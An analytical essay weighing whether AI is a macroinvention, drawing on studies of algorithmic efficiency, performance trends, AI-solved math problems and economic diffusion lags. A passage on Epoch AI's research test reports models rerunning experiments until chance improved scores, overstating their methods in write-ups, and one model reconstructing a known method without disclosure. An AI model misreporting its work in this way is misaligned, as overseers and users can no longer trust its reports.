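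Every step in this sequence had a precedent, as did Newcomen's engine, but there would be almost no macroinventions if that alone disqualified an invention. Another test is whether a step introduced a new principle. The perceptron is the strongest candidate, because it was an early working demonstration that a machine could acquire a skill by correcting its own errors. The transformer is a weaker one, because it rearranged existing parts, though very effectively. If AI contains a macroinvention, it is probably the perceptron, which is nearly seventy years old, and most of what has astonished people since 2022 is an improvement on earlier work.

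Several writers take a similar view of language models without using Mokyr's terms. Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, suspected in *What's in a name* that people would come to see them as a "substantial-but-incremental advance" on earlier machine learning. The economic historian Brad DeLong wrote in *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* that he had seen nothing to make him think they were more important than the spreadsheet. Both were judging what the models had done by the time they wrote, so their verdicts may not last. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, makes a comparison that depends less on when it was written, likening language models to the autoregressive models that economists have long used to forecast the next value in a series from the values before it. Language models also predict what comes next from what came before, but we can infer little from this similarity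 about what happens when the method is used on a vastly larger scale.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and normal technology

In their 2025 paper on AI's effect on growth, Baily and his co-authors ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope.

The light bulb made work safer and easier, but the gains stopped once every workplace had one. If an invention of this kind raises output per hour by 10 percent and takes ten years to spread, growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its old rate. The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer effect. Factories had driven their machines with belts from a central engine. Electric motors let managers rearrange the whole building, which led to further improvements. The microscope helped people make discoveries, and the gains could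 continue as long as the discoveries did.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They do not think it is just a series of small improvements, but one of their arguments could support that view. Past growth already includes the effects of computers, the internet and earlier machine learning. As those effects fade, generative AI will have to replace them before it can raise growth above its past rate. The digital revolution may simply be continuing at its usual pace, with generative AI "just its latest form". Even a radically new technology can leave the growth rate unchanged if growth has always depended on a supply of such technologies.

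Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are the best-known advocates of continuity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades because adoption is slow when firms have to reorganize and satisfy regulators. Their argument is compatible with AI being a macroinvention, since they also count electricity as a normal technology. Steam power was a macroinvention, and it too spread slowly.

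Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They now call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability.

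### Why it may be both

Mokyr argues that macroinventions and microinventions need each other, so a whole field should contain both. Steam power includes Newcomen's engine, Smeaton's adjustments and the Cornish engineers' monthly reports, which is too much to call one macroinvention. AI is at least as broad. It includes rule-based programs, industrial robots and neural networks, and Cockburn and colleagues complain that people often lump these together despite their very different prospects. It makes sense to ask whether the perceptron or the transformer was a macroinvention, but little sense to ask this about AI as a whole.

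The history fits this account well. Neural networks were a curiosity for decades because computers were too slow and data too scarce to make them useful, much as Barber's gas turbine was impractical until engineering improved. Once chips were faster and data more plentiful, neural networks became valuable, which gave people a reason to improve them further.

AI developers also seem to work much as the engineer John Smeaton did. Nuvolari observes that Mokyr chose Smeaton rather than Watt to represent the eighteenth century because Smeaton cared more about which designs worked best than about why. AI developers vary the size of a model, its data or its design, measure the result and keep what works, often without a theory that explains it. This is hard to reconcile with Mokyr's later view that improvement fades when people don't understand their techniques. Either measurement can substitute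 for understanding for longer than he thought, or progress in AI will slow unless developers come to understand why their methods work.

Answering "both" is weak because that answer could apply to almost any technology. It is informative only if someone identifies the radical step and shows that the later improvements depended on it.

### Where the positions part

People disagree about whether a few ideas or many small ones produced the gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that the transformer was important but that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have together improved training efficiency less than tenfold. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains to innovations that help more as models grow, and finds that most of the others tested helped only a little. Both results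 count against the idea that many small algorithmic improvements produced most of the gains. They still leave a large role for gradual improvement in chips. A graphics chip that cost about $300 in 2024 could do fifty times as many calculations per second as one that cost about $350 in 2007.

People also disagree about whether AI's performance has jumped above its earlier trend. A jump would suggest more than steady refinement, but a smooth trend would not rule out a macroinvention, because technology based on a new principle often performs badly at first and overtakes the older technology gradually.

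Whether AI can produce radical ideas of its own matters most to the claim that it is a method of invention. Baily and colleagues describe a dispute between researchers who think language models build an internal model of how things work and others who think the models rely on rules of thumb. If the second group is right, the models might help with microinventions but would struggle to discover a fundamental law. If AI can produce radical ideas, Mokyr's claim that incentives do little to bring about macroinventions would need revising, because a company could pay for a million attempts at a problem and so improve its chance of a lucky discovery.

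The remaining disagreement is about how quickly the economy will respond. A rapid response would be hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations determine the pace, but a slow one would be little evidence about whether AI began with a radical idea.

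## Evidence on whether AI breaks with past trends

### Where the efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, not counting improvements in chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to trace that gain to particular changes.

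The researchers started with a small transformer, swapped out its modern components (such as the method that keeps track of word order) one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads a passage one word at a time. At this small scale, the switch to the transformer and the later refinements together reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

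The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that each follows a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. C is the amount of computing used in training, A is a constant for each design, and α determines how quickly the avoidable loss falls as computing grows. They measured α at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At those values, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. A transformer without its later refinements had an α of 0.089, so the refinements barely changed how quickly the avoidable loss falls.

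A second change, in how to divide computing between model size and training data, also matters more at large scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing to make the model larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it.

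Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023, the transformer brought a 352-fold gain, the better scaling rule a 3.7-fold gain and everything else they counted a 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and the scaling rule for 16 percent. With about a millionth of that budget, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they would expect from a decade of better chips. A university group with a few chips would therefore have seen modest progress in methods over those years, far less than the largest companies saw.

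The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times larger than anything the team ran. If the difference between the two values of α were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, even if the curves still matched the small-scale measurements. But the transformer and the scaling rule account for most of the gain across that range. The estimate is also lower than Ho's 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Even if untested small improvements explained the whole shortfall, the two large changes would account for about 72 percent of the gain.

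Gundlach and colleagues' work favours the view that a few ideas produced most of the progress, at least in training efficiency up to 2023. They call this progress more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, using a word Mokyr took from evolutionary biology. Older evidence suggests steadier progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, go, physics simulation and other areas, which found that improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve. Language models may be an exception, or smaller improvements in those areas may have hidden a few important ones.

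An idea can produce a large gain and still have precedents, though, and the transformer's main component was already in use in 2014. The transformer's advantage also depended on computing budgets that grew about fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because budgets were growing. Robert Allen similarly argued that expensive labour encouraged the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. If the suggestion about AI is right, incentives played a larger role in producing the transformer, the most valuable idea in recent AI, than one would expect from Mokyr's account of macroinventions.

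### Measuring a jump

The research group AI Impacts has measured jumps in performance across the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, expresses each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump in years = (new value − expected value) ÷ earlier gain per year

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate the record would have been 610, so the machine is 190 units ahead of the trend, equal to 95 years of progress at that rate.

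AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and counts a jump of more than 100 years as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to be a real departure from it. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that this is a researcher's judgement. In 38 trends, the group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

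Some of the jumps came from breaks in design. Balloons reached 4,000 metres in 1784, a gain in altitude equal to 1,032 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size even though it worked much as other steamships did. Optical fibre did introduce a new principle, carrying messages as pulses of light in glass, yet the study found no jump of even ten years in telecommunications capacity between 1840 and 2015. The presence or absence of a jump in performance is therefore poor evidence of whether an invention broke with earlier designs.

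AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no such jump for AlexNet either, though it had only two years of earlier results to compare with. Ten years is a demanding threshold in a field where many tests are only a few years old.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore asked the more modest question of whether progress since 2023 fits a single straight line. On three of four measures, two lines fitted better, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, brought a one-off rise in performance and then progress two to three times as fast. On its general index of capabilities, Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points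 a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Reasoning models are still transformers with more training and more time to answer, so the faster trend probably came from something closer to a microinvention.

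The sharpest break from past trends is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. People and AI systems resolved 32 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

AI Impacts' formula gives a rough size for this. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so the trend predicted less than half a solution in six months. The excess over that prediction equals more than 33 years of progress. If every year had matched the record of four solutions, the expected number would have been two, and the excess of 30 would still equal seven and a half years of progress. The first figure is fairer because a record year doesn't represent the usual rate. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August,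 before most of these results, that many mathematicians already saw a "phase transition" in what AI models could do.

This is a jump in performance, and it counts against the view that AI is only getting steadily better. It does not show that the models work on a new principle, because djbinder counted solved problems, not changes in the models. Steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in output once a machine becomes good enough for a job. For example, steam engines used less fuel with each generation until it became worth running them far from coal mines. Part of the rise may also come from clearing a backlog, since a company can set a model to work on thousands of old problems at once. At 32 solved problems every six months, the list of 100 would run out in little more than a year.

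### Whether AI can produce radical ideas

A model can solve an open problem without a new idea, so it matters how the models solved these. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers that a model had written on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general statement to be false. A machine might find some of these by searching through many candidates, but proving a general statement requires an argument.

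Mathematicians who know the methods involved have found both creativity and borrowing in AI solutions. Roman Sauer, a respondent in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. They recombined existing methods, but in a way that Sauer, the leading expert on the trick, had not thought of.

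Other people have built on some of the results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that a week later human researchers adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture. A macroinvention should lead to a stream of further work like this, but one follow-up result after a week is very little evidence of such a stream.

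Also, in Mokyr's terms, theorems add at most to useful knowledge. They are not techniques, and someone still has to make something with them. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find some.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new way to give a language model further training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

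GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying techniques it already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which was no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how new and effective their methods were. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, partly rebuilt that method without disclosing it. None of the newer models matched the human method, so carrying out an idea was difficult even for a model that already had it.

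Oddly, models can settle famous conjectures yet fail to improve a training method. The human invention they failed to match was itself a microinvention, a refinement of existing practice. One explanation is that mathematical results are easier to verify. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, whereas a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy, and a model can misread the result or mislead its readers about it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify from more open-ended research.

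People remember the 234 problems that OpenAI's model fully solved, but those were about 6 percent of the problems it tried, so they are weak evidence that a model would solve any particular problem. Epoch AI set only one problem, and two failures on it are weak evidence that models can't invent techniques.

AI already speeds up small improvements when the goal is clear and results are easy to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, a distinction similar to Mokyr's between microinventions and macroinventions.

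The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that AI is a method of invention, most clearly in mathematics. It includes no example of AI producing a radical new technique. People also still do some of the work, even when generic prompts hide it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that human expertise can enter through choosing problems, training the model and checking its answers.

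The mathematical results also show that a company can buy attempts at a discovery cheaply, which weakens Mokyr's claim that rewards do little to produce radical ideas. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for $400,000 to $4 million.

### How quickly the economy responds

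New technologies have usually taken decades to raise productivity noticeably. Crafts estimated that steam added only about 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent and even longer after Newcomen's first engine. Electricity took about 40 years, from the opening of the first American power stations in the early 1880s to the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s. Computing took about 25 years, counting from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s.

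Some of the delay occurs because a technology can't add much to growth until many industries use it. Its contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy's costs multiplied by the rate at which it gets cheaper or better. If steam power accounts for 1 percent of costs and becomes 5 percent cheaper each year, it adds only 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, however original the steam engine is.

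Software development shows a similar delay on a small scale. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described that September, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of making software. If it were a little over a third of the work, and the rest took as long as before, writing code 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by about 30 percent. Teams would then gain more by speeding up design, review and testing than by speeding up coding further.

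Strong test results do not guarantee that a model can do a whole job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

This evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations determine the pace of change, at least for now, but it is little help in judging whether AI is a macroinvention. A radical invention has little effect until the improvements that make it practical arrive, and a minor one has little effect because it saves little. Productivity figures for the early decades therefore look the same for both. For example, an economist who had only Crafts's numbers for 1800 would have had good reason to think steam was unimportant.

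The length of AI's lag so far is unclear. If the radical step was the perceptron of 1958, the lag is already nearly 70 years, which is close to steam's record. If it was the transformer of 2017, only nine years have passed, and neither electricity nor computing had done much for productivity after nine years.
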